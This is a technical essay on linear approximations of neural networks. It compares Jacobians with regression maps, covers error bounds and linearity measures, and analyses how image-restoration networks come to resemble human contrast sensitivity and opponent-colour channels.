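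Statisticians call this identity Stein's lemma. Engineers know it through Bussgang's theorem, from a 1952 technical report by Julian Bussgang. Suppose one of two correlated Gaussian signals passes through a nonlinear device whose output at any time depends only on the input at that time. The theorem states that the device only rescales the correlation between the signals. *Identification of block-oriented nonlinear systems starting from linear approximations* (2016) gives the scale factor as the average slope of the device. *Using the Best Linear Approximation With Varying Excitation Signals* (2018) extends the theorem to signals with a nonzero mean, where the factor depends on both the mean and the variance of the input. A regression map also has an operating point of sorts, which consists of the average image and the spread around it.

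For a network with many inputs and outputs, let C_x be the covariance matrix of the inputs and C_yx the matrix of covariances between outputs and inputs. With the means removed, the regression map is C_yx C_x⁻¹. Integrating by parts for one input at a time gives C_yx = E[J(x)] C_x, and so

C_yx C_x⁻¹ = E[J(x)]

For Gaussian inputs, then, the regression map is the average of the Jacobians at all the inputs. In a ReLU network, this averages over all the on-off patterns of the units, whereas the Jacobian at grey uses only one. Some work on language models also averages Jacobians directly.

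### Why photographs need not obey the identity

Photographs are not Gaussian. Li and colleagues describe the oscillating components of photographs as heavy-tailed, meaning that most values are close to zero and a few are very large. Much of a typical photograph is smooth, and a few edges produce most of the contrast. Heavy tails can have a large effect on a tanh unit even when the mean and variance of its inputs stay the same.

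| Inputs, all with mean 0 and variance 1 | Slope at 0 | Average slope | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard normal | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 0 eight times in nine, otherwise −3 or 3 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The input in the last row is the most like a photograph. It is usually 0, where the unit's slope is 1, but inputs of 0 have no weight in the regression, so the rare large inputs determine the result.

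The formula C_yx C_x⁻¹ still gives the best linear fit for any distribution of inputs. *Bussgang revisited* (2024) points out that one can split the output into a part proportional to the input and a part uncorrelated with it even when the input is not Gaussian. But the fit is then no longer an average of derivatives.

With more than one pixel, the regression map can link an output to the wrong pixel. Demir and Björnson note that when a device distorts each input separately and the inputs are non-Gaussian, the matrix will generally have entries that link one input to another's output. For example, suppose a network clips each of two pixels to the range from −1 to 1 and receives the images (1, 1), (3, 1), (−1, −1) and (−3, −1) equally often. The left output is then 1, 1, −1, −1, which always equals the right pixel. The regression map therefore predicts the left output with a weight of 0 on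 the left pixel and 1 on the right pixel, although the network computes that output from the left pixel alone. The Jacobian at (0, 0) has the correct weights, 1 and 0.

An equivalent receptive field taken from a regression map can thus include pixels that have no influence on the output. The fields that Li and colleagues obtained by regression extend beyond a single 5 × 5 filter. Stacked layers would produce some of that width anyway, but the image statistics may have added to it.

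A regression map can still have waves as eigenfunctions. Suppose that moving an image one place round the ring always gives an equally likely image. Replacing every x by Tx then leaves C_x and C_yx unchanged, so C_x = T C_x T⁻¹ and, since f(Tx) = T f(x), C_yx = T C_yx T⁻¹. Both matrices commute with T, so C_yx C_x⁻¹ does too, and its eigenfunctions are waves however nonlinear the network is. Wave eigenfunctions are therefore evidence that the network commutes with shifts and that shifted images are equally likely, but not that the network is close to linear.

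### When the regression map hides the network

The optimal linear restorer and the regression map differ by (X_c − Y) X⁺, the best linear predictor of the network's error from its input. Training tends to shrink this difference, because the network can learn to remove error that is predictable from its input.

A network with the lowest possible squared error outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced the degraded one. Its error is uncorrelated with its input, so the two matrices are equal. *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network* (2026) uses this fact for denoising, where the best linear estimate of a clean patch, with a constant term included in the fit, is also the best linear approximation to the ideal denoiser.

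A single pixel illustrates the consequence. Suppose the clean value is −1 or 1, equally often, and the noise is normal with variance 1. The ideal denoiser for this pixel happens to be tanh x, whose slope at 0 is 1. The noisy value has variance 2 and its covariance with the clean value is 1, so the optimal linear restorer is 1/2, and the regression map of the ideal denoiser is also exactly 1/2. (The average slope is 0.45, so the noise has brought the inputs closer to obeying Stein's lemma without making them Gaussian.)

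Suppose instead that the clean value is Gaussian with variance 1. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the ideal denoiser for Gaussian data, which multiplies the component along each principal direction by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the variance of the data in that direction and σ² is the variance of the noise. Here both variances are 1, so the ideal denoiser is x/2 and all three matrices equal 1/2.

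One of the two ideal denoisers levels off and the other does not, but they have the same regression map. This holds for images as well. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) cites a classic result that the best linear denoiser for any data is the ideal denoiser for Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. The covariance of the images and the noise therefore mostly determines the regression map of a well-trained denoiser. Distinguishing one good network from another requires the Jacobian or some other measurement that depends on the operating point.

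A limited number of images also affects the fit. *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime* (2026) studies matrices fitted by least squares to artificially noised samples. These matrices approach the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser when the covariance is known exactly, as the number of samples per dimension grows. Li and colleagues found that on new images their optimal linear restorer had an error of 13.1, compared with 12.5 to 12.7 for the regression maps of their networks. No matrix can have a lower squared error than the optimal one on the images used for the fit, so the restorer's higher error on new images probably comes from overfitting. A network's outputs are smoother than the clean photographs, so a matrix fitted to them may pick up less chance detail.

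### Black, grey and the missing mean

Gomez-Villa and colleagues define their matrix as the Jacobian at zero, but then say that plain linear regression can supply it. They fitted the matrix to the network's responses to 130,000 image patches, so the eigenfunctions they report are those of a regression map. Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, acknowledge the difference. They say the earlier work used regression because computing the Jacobian was "tedious", and they associate the Jacobian, rather than the regression map, with the low-contrast regime of the CSF. But an appendix to their paper still refers to matrices fitted by regression as Jacobians.

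The papers also differ in what they call zero. For Li and colleagues, it is a flat grey patch with zero contrast. Gomez-Villa and colleagues call it the "null stimulus" and express their images in RGB digital counts from 0 to 255, where a list of zeros, taken literally, is a black image. A grating cannot have black as its mean level, because half of its bars would have to be darker than black, and computing its contrast would require dividing by a mean of zero. The gains could also differ between grey and black, as they did in the two-channel network of the previous section when its uniform level changed from 0 to 2.

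Both papers assume that the network maps zero to zero. This means that black comes out black if zero is black, and that grey comes out as the same grey if inputs and outputs are measured as differences from grey. A good restoration network should nearly satisfy both conditions, but neither constrains the slopes at black and grey.

The choice of zero affects the regression too, because the formula Y X⁺ has no constant term. Suppose a network halves every pixel's difference from mid-grey (0.5), on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Inputs of 0.25 and 0.75 come out as 0.375 and 0.625. The regression gives the correct slope of 0.5 if the means are removed first, but 0.9 if they aren't, because the fitted line then has to map black to black.

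If the images have the same statistics at every position, their mean is uniform, and so is the mean of the outputs. Leaving the means in then changes only the response at frequency 0. The gains for gratings stay the same, but the fitted response to an overall change in brightness or colour can be badly wrong.

### Computing the regression map

Fitting a regression map involves running the network on many images and solving a least-squares problem. Gomez-Villa and colleagues used 130,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours. Each patch contains 768 values, so they had about 170 patches for every weight in a row of the matrix. A full image of 128 × 128 pixels contains 64 times as many values. Solving the problem would take roughly 260,000 times as long, because the time grows with the cube of the number of values per image, and a unique solution would require at least 49,152 images.

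The small patches make the map coarse at low frequencies. At the 70 pixels per degree that Gomez-Villa and colleagues assume, the waves that complete whole cycles in 16 pixels have frequencies of 0, 4.4, 8.8 cycles per degree and so on. The human CSF peaks near 4 cycles per degree, so only the uniform pattern represents the frequencies below the peak. Borders also affect a larger share of a small patch. Two layers of 5 × 5 filters extend four pixels from each output, so at most the central 8 × 8 pixels, a quarter of the patch, have all their inputs inside it.

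Assuming shift invariance lets one treat each frequency separately and avoid the large matrix. Gomez-Villa and colleagues did this for 2,046 full-size images, dividing the spectrum of the outputs by that of the inputs. If such a quotient uses only amplitudes, it can differ from a regression, because it counts any distortion that the network adds at a frequency as part of the gain, while a regression leaves out whatever is uncorrelated with the input.

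### Computing the Jacobian

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each step of a program as the program runs. In forward mode, it carries a disturbance v through the network and returns the Jacobian-vector product Jv. If v is a grating, this product is the linearised response to that grating. Reverse mode is the backward pass of the previous section, and each pass gives one row of J. A pass in either mode usually takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

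For a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels, computing the entire Jacobian takes 49,152 passes, and storing it at four bytes per entry takes nearly 10 gigabytes. But at a uniform image, it takes only three reverse passes, one for each output colour at a central pixel, followed by Fourier transforms. The exact Jacobian therefore takes less computation there than a regression map.

Finite differences need no derivatives at all. One runs the network with and without a disturbance and computes

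Jv ≈ (f(x₀ + δv) − f(x₀)) / δ

The step δ has to be small enough for the network to be nearly linear over it. For tanh at 0, the error is 24% with a step of 1 and 0.3% with a step of 0.1. But if the step is very small, the two outputs are almost equal and their difference loses precision. If the outputs are close to 1 and the computer stores seven digits, a step of one millionth leaves about one reliable digit in the difference.

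Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, use a step of 1 for large networks that generate images by removing noise. This step is less coarse here than for the single tanh unit because their v has length 1, so if v is spread evenly over 10,000 numbers, each changes by only 0.01. The step can still be too long for a linear approximation if v is concentrated on a few numbers. Repeating the calculation with a smaller δ would show whether it is.

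When the operating point is a photograph, the eigenfunctions are unknown, and one usually wants only those with the largest eigenvalues. Graikos and colleagues find them by block power iteration:

1. Start with n random patterns.
2. Multiply each pattern by J, using finite differences.
3. Make the resulting patterns perpendicular to each other and give each a length of 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

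Each multiplication by J enlarges the components with large eigenvalues relative to the others, and step 3 keeps the patterns from all converging on the same one. With 10 patterns and 10 rounds, the procedure takes about 100 runs of the network and never stores J.

The speed of convergence depends on the ratios between eigenvalues. If the last eigenvalue sought is 0.90 and the next one is 0.85, ten rounds reduce the unwanted pattern only to 56% of its original relative size. At a uniform image, waves of neighbouring frequencies often have similar gains, so the method would be slow. It is also unnecessary there because the eigenfunctions are already known.

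The procedure also assumes that J is symmetric, or nearly so. Graikos and colleagues justify this by a result that ideal denoisers have symmetric Jacobians, and they treat eigenvalues and singular values as interchangeable. They report the length of Jv for each final pattern v as its eigenvalue, which loses any minus sign. For other networks the values can be misleading. In the earlier example of a red output mixed from red and green, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0 and the singular values are 1 and 0, but the procedure converges to pure red and pure green and gives 0.6 and 0.8. Alternating multiplication by J and by its transpose gives the correct singular values, but multiplying by the transpose requires reverse-mode differentiation in addition to forward runs.

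## Testing how well a linear map describes a network

A Jacobian is judged by how closely it matches a network near one input, and a regression map by how closely it matches on average over many inputs. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that the Jacobian's usable range is shorter where the network curves more. A matrix can do well by one standard and badly by the other, so a statement such as "the network is 95% linear" means little unless it specifies the matrix, the inputs and the measure of error.

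### Remainder bounds for smooth networks

In a smooth network, the second derivatives limit the Jacobian's error. Suppose that the second derivative of one output is nowhere larger than H on the straight line from x₀ to x₀ + d. Then

|f(x₀ + d) − f(x₀) − J d| ≤ (H/2) |d|²

where |d| is the length of the disturbance and J here is the row of the Jacobian for that output. *GAUGE* (2026), a paper on classification with missing data, proves this inequality and points out that H only has to hold on the line itself, not everywhere. Halving the disturbance divides the bound by four.

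The second derivative of tanh is never larger than 0.77, so at an operating point of 0, the error bound for a step of 1 is 0.38. The actual error is 0.24. For a step of 0.1, the bound is 0.0038 and the actual error is 0.0003, because tanh has no curvature at 0. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) tightens the bound with an "anchored" constant, which compares slopes elsewhere only with the slope at the operating point. For tanh at 0, this constant is 0.58, which lowers the bound for a step of 1 to 0.29.

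Nobody can find the largest second derivative of a deep network by inspection, so Entesari and colleagues build up a bound layer by layer. Let g be the network so far and f the next layer, and let S stand for the steepest slope of each. Then

H of the combination ≤ H_g S_f + H_f S_g²

The first term is the curvature of g multiplied by the next layer's slope. The second is the next layer's curvature multiplied by the square of g's slope, since a steeper g moves the next layer's input further. For example, the layer tanh(2x) has a maximum slope of 2 and a maximum second derivative of 3.1. The bound on the second derivative rises to 18 for two such layers and 86 for three. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the step must stay below 0.08 for one layer and below 0.015 for three.

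These bounds overstate the curvature, because the steepest slopes and the sharpest bends rarely occur at the same input. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reported that its bounds rose significantly between two-layer and three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, and that they are likely to be loose for very deep networks. The bounds became tight only when training penalised curvature. A small bound therefore proves that a linearisation is good, but a linearisation can also be good when the bound is large.

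*Neural Expansion* (2026) also measured the range directly for small networks that classify handwritten digits, using 50 images and 100 directions per image. The range in each direction is the largest step at which the cosine similarity between the network's output and the linear prediction stays above 0.95. The untrained network had a range of only 0.2 to 0.4. Training extended the range, and the advantage appeared at around the 300th to 400th singular vector, where the singular values level off.

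A cosine similarity of 0.95 is a lenient threshold because it allows an angle of 18° between the two outputs. Even with the best possible rescaling of the prediction, the remaining error is 31% of the size of the network's output. Cosine similarity also ignores size. If the linear map predicts (2, 1) and the network produces (1, 0.5), the similarity is 1, although the prediction is twice as large as the output. Saturation often causes this kind of error.

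### Linear regions of ReLU networks

The curvature bound does not apply to a ReLU network, because its Jacobian jumps where a unit switches on or off. Within a linear region, a set of inputs for which the same units are on, the network is exactly affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). For example, a single ReLU at an input of 0.01 has slope 1, and the linear prediction is exact for any increase and for any decrease up to 0.01. If the input decreases by 0.03, the predicted drop in output is 0.03, but the actual drop is 0.01. The error grows in proportion to the distance past the region's border.

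In trained networks these regions can be very small. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of local linearity in deep learning CT denoising networks*, studied a ReLU network that removes noise from CT scans. They inserted an artificial lesion into a lung image, raised its contrast in tiny steps and recorded every unit that switched on or off. A change of about 10⁻⁸ per millimetre in X-ray attenuation was enough to move the input into a new region. Bone attenuates X-rays by about 0.034 per millimetre, over three million times as much. Yet the Jacobians of many neighbouring regions were very similar.

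The average of 1,000 ReLUs whose switching points are evenly spaced between −1 and 1 shows how both can be true. Its linear regions are only 0.002 wide, but the slope changes by just 0.001 at each border. At an input of 0 the slope is 0.5. A step of 0.1 from there crosses 50 borders, and the linear prediction underestimates the change in output by about 5%. With a million ReLUs the regions would be a thousand times narrower, but the error would still be about 5%. The accuracy of the linear prediction depends on how much the Jacobian changes over the distance of interest, and the width of one region is almost no guide to that.

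Fan and colleagues therefore define approximately linear regions by a tolerance for error. They lay a grid over features such as the lesion's contrast and size, compute the Jacobian at the centre, and use it to predict the network's output at every other grid point. If any error exceeds the tolerance, the point with the largest error becomes a second operating point, with its own Jacobian. The search continues until each grid point has at least one Jacobian that predicts its output within the tolerance. A small number of operating points sufficed. The number was similar when they replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, but larger for networks trained to remove more noise and for a transformer, which has a different design. A stricter tolerance would also raise the number. The grid covers only a few chosen features, because its size grows exponentially with the number of features, so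 the result does not extend to arbitrary changes in the image.

### The linear fraction

The most common summary is a single percentage, the linear fraction: the share of a network's response that a given linear map reproduces on a given set of inputs. If y is the network's response and ŷ the map's prediction, two definitions are in use:

- by energy, 1 − Σ|y − ŷ|² / Σ|y|²
- by amplitude, 1 − √(Σ|y − ŷ|² / Σ|y|²)

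Gomez-Villa and colleagues report a score of 94% for a small restoration network. They call it a fraction of the response's energy, but the caption of their example defines the measure by root-mean-square error. If the score is by energy, the unexplained 6% corresponds to a root-mean-square residual of √0.06, or about 24%, whereas a score of 94% by amplitude leaves a residual of only 6%.

Comparing the fit with a trivial map can help decide between such readings. Suppose that photographs have a root-mean-square pixel value of 130 out of 255, and that a network completely removes noise with a standard deviation of 25, the level used in that study. A matrix that returns the noisy image unchanged then leaves a residual of 25, which is 19% of 130. It scores 81% by amplitude and 96% by energy, although it removes no noise. A least-squares fit cannot do worse than this matrix on the images used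 for the fit. The reported 94% is below 96%, so if the photographs were roughly this bright, it more probably refers to amplitude.

The trivial map scores well because most of the energy in a photograph lies in its average brightness, which nearly any restoration map preserves. Suppose, hypothetically, that the mean carries 80% of the energy in a set of images and six octaves (doublings of frequency) share the rest equally, so each has 3.3%. If the network passes every frequency unchanged, a map that returns nothing in the top octave still scores about 97% by energy. In a two-dimensional image, the top octave can contain three-quarters of all the frequencies, so most of the map's eigenvalues could be wrong. Removing the mean first lowers the score to 83%, and scoring each octave separately shows the failure directly, because the top octave scores zero.

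The score also depends on which matrix one tests. *Model discovery to link neural activity to behavioral tasks* defines a "linear approximation score" as the fraction of the variance in a network's output that a first-order expansion at the average input explains, so a linear function scores 1. Because the score uses variance instead of energy, matching a constant output does not raise it. For a single tanh unit with normally distributed inputs, this score and the corresponding score for a regression are as follows.

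| Standard deviation of inputs | Slope at 0 | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | −170% | 84% |

A negative score means that the prediction is worse than a constant. The slope at 0 keeps predicting larger outputs after tanh has levelled off, but it is still correct for faint patterns in all three rows. The Jacobian at grey can therefore be accurate near grey even if it scores poorly on photographs. A high score for a regression map does not show that this Jacobian is accurate.

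### Additivity, scaling and new frequencies

One can test additivity and scaling without computing a matrix, by measuring how far disturbances move the output from its value at the operating point. For tanh at 0, a disturbance of 0.5 changes the output by 0.46, so linearity predicts a change of 0.92 for a disturbance of 1, but the actual change is 0.76.

A strongly nonlinear network can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a ReLU network has no added constants in its layers, multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so it passes every scaling test around an input of zero with positive factors. It can still fail additivity, as the single ReLU did with inputs of 2 and −2. Additivity holds automatically for two spots so far apart that no unit responds to both, so overlapping patterns are a more demanding test.

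Another check is to add a grating to a uniform image and look for new frequencies in the output. These indicate nonlinearity, or aliasing if the network has strided layers. But the absence of new frequencies is only weak evidence that the network is linear. For example, tanh turns a finely sampled sine wave of amplitude 1 into a wave of amplitude 0.81 at the same frequency, plus one of amplitude 0.054 at three times the frequency. The gain is 19% lower than for a very small wave, but the new wave holds less than half a percent of the output's energy, and a later layer that blurs the image may remove it.

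At some input frequencies, the new wave does not show up as a new frequency. For example, tanh turns the repeating signal 1, 0, −1, 0 into 0.76, 0, −0.76, 0, which has the same frequency as the input. The wave at three times that frequency is too fast for the sampling rate, so it appears at the original frequency. A search for new frequencies would therefore miss this saturation, but a scaling test at several contrasts would detect it.

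### Other classes of images

A map may also fit one kind of image only because of the statistics of those images. In an extreme case, the regression map for the previous section's clipping network used only the right pixel to predict the left output. For the new image (1, 0), the map predicts a left output of 0, but the network returns 1.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues fitted their matrix to photographs and then applied it to a visual illusion, a simple pattern of uniform patches. The predicted and actual responses looked similar for both, but more so for the photographs. Fan and colleagues applied a Jacobian from one anatomical background to another, and its error increased. Both results show that testing a map on held-out images of the same kind is not enough. Photographs contain few isolated gratings, so a map that predicts responses to photographs still needs a separate test on gratings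 before anyone reads its eigenvalues as gains.

### How much the Jacobian varies

A linear network has the same Jacobian at every input, so the variation in a network's Jacobian across inputs measures its nonlinearity. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, applied this idea to networks that predict brain activity. Four people had viewed thousands of photographs in a brain scanner. An existing image network, CLIP, turned each photograph into 768 numbers, and a second, four-layer network learned to predict the response at each point in the brain from these numbers. The researchers trained one version with ReLUs and a linear version without them.

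The two versions predicted brain responses about equally well, but the Jacobians of the ReLU version varied across the 1,000 test photographs. They varied least for the primary visual cortex, more for intermediate areas, and most for higher areas, including those that respond to faces, bodies and places. Gao and colleagues interpret this as nonlinearity increasing along the visual pathway.

That interpretation is less secure because a linear model predicts the data equally well, so the variation may come from the fitted network more than from the brain. The Jacobians are also taken with respect to CLIP's 768 numbers, so they leave out any nonlinearity between the photograph and those numbers. Gao and colleagues caution that scanners measure blood flow, which responds nonlinearly to neural activity, and they treat their index as a property of the encoding model, not a direct measure of neurons.

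Another weakness of the index is that it can be 0 for a nonlinear unit. For each output, one averages the Jacobians over all inputs, measures how far each Jacobian is from the average, and takes the standard deviation of these distances. Consider a single ReLU that is on for exactly half of the inputs. Its slope is 1 or 0 and the average is 0.5, so every slope is exactly 0.5 from the average. The distances do not vary, so the index is 0, the same as for a linear unit. If the ReLU is on for three-quarters of the inputs, the index is 0.22. The average distance, which the procedure already computes, would avoid this problem because it is 0.5 in the first case and 0.375 in the second. In networks with many units, the distances are unlikely to be all equal. In simulations with random weights, the index was 0 without activations and between about 0.11 and 0.16 with them.

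Moon compares two operating points in more detail, using controllability and observability from control theory. Controllability measures how strongly each hidden unit responds to small changes in the input, and observability measures how strongly the output responds to each hidden unit. If B is the Jacobian from the input to all hidden units, and C the Jacobian from them to the output, then BBᵀ describes controllability and CᵀC describes observability. The eigenvectors of the product of these two matrices are patterns of hidden activity, called modes, and the square roots of its eigenvalues measure how strongly each mode carries changes from input to output. In Moon's construction, C contains only direct connections, so first-layer units have an observability of zero even though they affect the output through the second layer. The product CB is then the ordinary Jacobian J, and the strengths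 of the modes are its singular values.

One of Moon's networks has two inputs, two hidden layers of three GELU units each, and two outputs. At the input (0.3, −0.2), the leading mode has a strength of 0.198 and the other only 0.003, so nearly all small changes pass through one pattern of hidden activity. At (−2, −2), the first-layer units receive strongly negative values, where GELU is nearly flat. The controllability of the hidden units falls to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level, and the leading mode involves a different mix of units. Moon reports a strength of 0.060 for this mode, while the weights printed in the paper give about 0.033, but both are far below 0.198. A description of the network's main internal pathway at one operating point can therefore be wrong about both its strength and its composition at another.

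### Certifying a neighbourhood

Comparing a handful of operating points leaves gaps between them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to bound the linearisation error over a whole neighbourhood, in which every input number may change by up to ε. They study transformers, the networks behind language models, for which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured Jacobian errors of about 5% for small steps through single layers. For output i, their bound is

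error ≤ ε × the largest value of |∇f_i(z) − ∇f_i(x₀)|₁

where ∇f_i is row i of the Jacobian, z ranges over the neighbourhood, and |…|₁ adds up the absolute differences. The bound is a proven result, but finding the largest value exactly is too hard for a transformer. Zhang and colleagues instead compute the Jacobian at 30 sampled points, take the largest difference, and enlarge the result by a safety factor.

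They also give a bound that needs no sampling, 2Sε√n. Here n is the number of inputs and S is an upper limit on the network's steepest slope, found by multiplying the limits for each layer. For a small four-layer transformer with 32 inputs, the two methods compare as follows.

| Layers linearised | ε | Bound without sampling | Sampled estimate, with safety factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.15 | 0.0046 |
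| 1 | 0.010 | 2.29 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 10.7 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 21.5 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 125 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 249 | 0.22 |

Doubling ε multiplies the sampled estimates by between 3.6 and 6.5, roughly the factor of 4 expected from the curvature bound. The other bound doubles because it ignores curvature and adds the largest possible change in the network's output to the largest possible change in the linear prediction. It therefore cannot show that the two agree.

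The sampled estimate is at most 1.33% of this bound. Zhang and colleagues present this as support for sampling, but the bound is so loose that an estimate that was far too small would also lie below it. Sampling can miss the worst point in the neighbourhood, and the safety factor is a guess at how far the estimate then falls short. Only the certificates for the first layer of a transformer are proofs, because those for deeper layers and for the final output depend on this estimate.

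The guess failed at least once, when Zhang and colleagues tried to certify that no disturbance in the neighbourhood could change the next word predicted by GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. With a safety factor of 1.5 in one part of the calculation, they issued two certificates that a search for counterexamples proved false. After they raised the factor to 2, the search found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, BERT-tiny. The larger factor also reduced the share of GPT-2 inputs certified at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%, while the search had found no way to change the prediction for 90%.

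Testing even a small neighbourhood can reveal differences between components that look alike at a single input. Earlier research had identified two attention heads (parts that determine how much each word draws on the others) in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, they could prove that the first head's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the second head in only one. However, these neighbourhoods contain no other actual text, because even an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the change needed to replace a word or word fragment with its nearest alternative.

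## What linear analysis found in image-restoration networks

Gomez-Villa, Martin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can Be Deceived by Visual Illusions* that networks trained on simple image-processing tasks reproduce some of the brightness and colour illusions that people experience. To find out why, they linearised several such networks in a follow-up study. The linear maps resembled human contrast sensitivity, with one light–dark channel and two colour channels of much narrower bandwidth. The maps also had the form that a 1940s theory predicts from the statistics of photographs.

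### The networks and their regression map

The shallow networks in the study take a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels and return one of the same size. They have two hidden layers, each with eight feature maps, 5 × 5 kernels and no striding. The activation is a sigmoid, which levels off at 0 and 1. One network was trained to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 on a scale from 0 to 255, another to undo a Gaussian blur with a width of 2 pixels, and a third to restore images that were blurred and then made noisy. Training minimised the mean squared error on photographs from ImageNet.

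Most of the analysis concerns the third network. Its matrix is the 768 × 768 regression map fitted to 130,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, not the Jacobian at grey.

The study's journal version, *Color illusions also deceive CNNs for low-level vision tasks* (2020), revises this matrix's linear fraction on photographs from 94% to 93%. Trivial maps also score well on this measure, so the quality of the restored images is more informative. The journal version reports that quality for the other two tasks. Replacing the shallow denoiser with a regression map raises the error from 11.2% to 12.5% of the clean signal, and replacing the deblurring network with one raises it from 17.1% to 19.0%.

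Those two maps might have fitted better with more data. Gomez-Villa and colleagues used only 2,000 patches of 20 × 20 pixels, fewer than two for every weight in a row of the map. For normally distributed data, regression theory predicts that a map fitted to so few patches leaves about 2.5 times as much energy unexplained on new patches as one fitted to unlimited data.

### Receptive fields, waves and opponent colours

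The 768 values of a patch list all the red pixels first, then the green, then the blue. The matrix therefore has nine blocks, three that map a colour to itself and six that map one colour to another. Each block is nearly Toeplitz, as expected from a convolutional network.

Each row, rearranged as an image, is the equivalent receptive field of one output value. The weights on the output's own colour form a smooth bump, like a blur. The weights on the other two colours have a centre–surround shape, with opposite signs in the middle and around it. For example, one green output near the middle of the patch has a positive centre that draws mainly on green and a negative surround that draws on red and blue. Cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, have broadly similar fields.

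The eigenfunctions are waves that extend across the whole patch, as shift invariance predicts. Shift invariance does not determine their colours, which lie close to three fixed directions: light–dark, pink–green and yellow-orange–blue. The light–dark waves have the largest eigenvalues. The matrix is almost symmetric, so the eigenfunctions are nearly perpendicular to each other.

These directions resemble the channels of opponent-colour theory, which holds that human vision encodes colour as light against dark, red against green and yellow against blue. Gomez-Villa and colleagues made the comparison by treating the three directions as primary colours and computing how much of each is needed to match light of every wavelength. The light–dark amount is positive throughout the spectrum and the other two change sign, as in Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson's classical measurements of human observers.

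Gomez-Villa and colleagues also compared the bandwidths of the three channels by splitting the eigenfunctions into the three colour directions and adding up their spectra, weighting each by its eigenvalue. The light–dark channel passes a much wider range of frequencies than either colour channel. Human vision has the same imbalance, which is why fine coloured stripes blend into a uniform tint at a distance where equally fine black and white ones are still visible.

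### Filters measured on whole images

For a detailed comparison with the human CSF, Gomez-Villa and colleagues used the ratios of output to input spectra from their 2,046 full-size images. They computed these ratios along the classical human opponent axes, so they assumed the opponent colours in this step. The eigenanalysis of the small patches supports that assumption.

The filters depend on the task. The denoising network is low-pass, keeping coarse patterns and weakening fine ones. The deblurring network is high-pass in that it amplifies fine patterns, but it also preserves coarse ones. The network trained on both tasks combines the two behaviours, and its filters are the most similar to the human curves, with a band-pass light–dark channel and low-pass colour channels.

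ImageNet photographs come from unknown cameras, and some may have been sharpened or otherwise edited, which could have distorted the filters. To check, Gomez-Villa and colleagues retrained on two databases of calibrated, spatially unaltered images, whose pixel values are physical measurements of colour. The filters they show for the deblurring network were qualitatively the same.

### The Wiener gain

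A short calculation explains the low-pass filters. Let S be the average power of clean images at some frequency and σ² the power of the noise. A filter with gain g removes a share 1 − g of the image's wave and lets through a share g of the noise. If image and noise are uncorrelated, the average squared error is

(1 − g)² S + g² σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives the best gain, known as the Wiener gain:

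g = S / (S + σ²)

The filter should therefore keep frequencies at which the image is stronger than the noise and suppress the others. In photographs, power falls steeply with frequency. Simoncelli (2005), in *Statistical Modeling of Photographic Images*, derives the form of this decline from two symmetries. If shifting an image does not change its probability, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, and each frequency has its own power. If enlarging an image does not change the statistics either, the power must follow a power law, A/f^γ. Measured values of γ are near 2. Kothapalli and Olshausen (2026), in *Denoising Images with Natural Scene Statistics*, also start from a 1/f² spectrum.

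If S = 1/f² and σ² = 0.01, with frequency in arbitrary units, the image has 100 times the power of the noise at f = 1, and the gain is 0.99. At f = 10 they have equal power and the gain is 0.50. At f = 30 the noise has nine times the power of the image, and the gain is 0.10. With this spectrum, the gain falls to one half at f = 1/σ, so doubling the amplitude of the noise would move that point from f = 10 to f = 5.

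### Why the colours are opponent

The same reasoning applies to colour. Red, green and blue values in a photograph tend to rise and fall together. Suppose, for illustration, that they are equally variable, with a correlation of 0.9 between red and green, 0.9 between green and blue, and 0.8 between red and blue. Let C be the matrix of these correlations. Because the noise is independent and equally strong in all three colours, the best linear denoiser at f = 1 is C(C + σ²I)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. It has the same eigenvectors as C, so one can apply the Wiener gain along each eigenvector separately, using the corresponding eigenvalue of C as the power. The results below assume that all the powers fall as 1/f² and that σ² is again 0.01.

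| Colour direction | Red, green, blue | Power at f = 1 | Frequency at which the gain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| light–dark | 1, 1.04, 1 | 2.73 | 16.5 |
| orange–blue | 1, 0, −1 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| pink–green | 1, −1.93, 1 | 0.07 | 2.6 |

Three invented correlations are enough to produce the three colour directions found in the network, and the light–dark channel has the widest bandwidth. The only substantial assumption is that neighbouring parts of the spectrum are more alike than distant ones.

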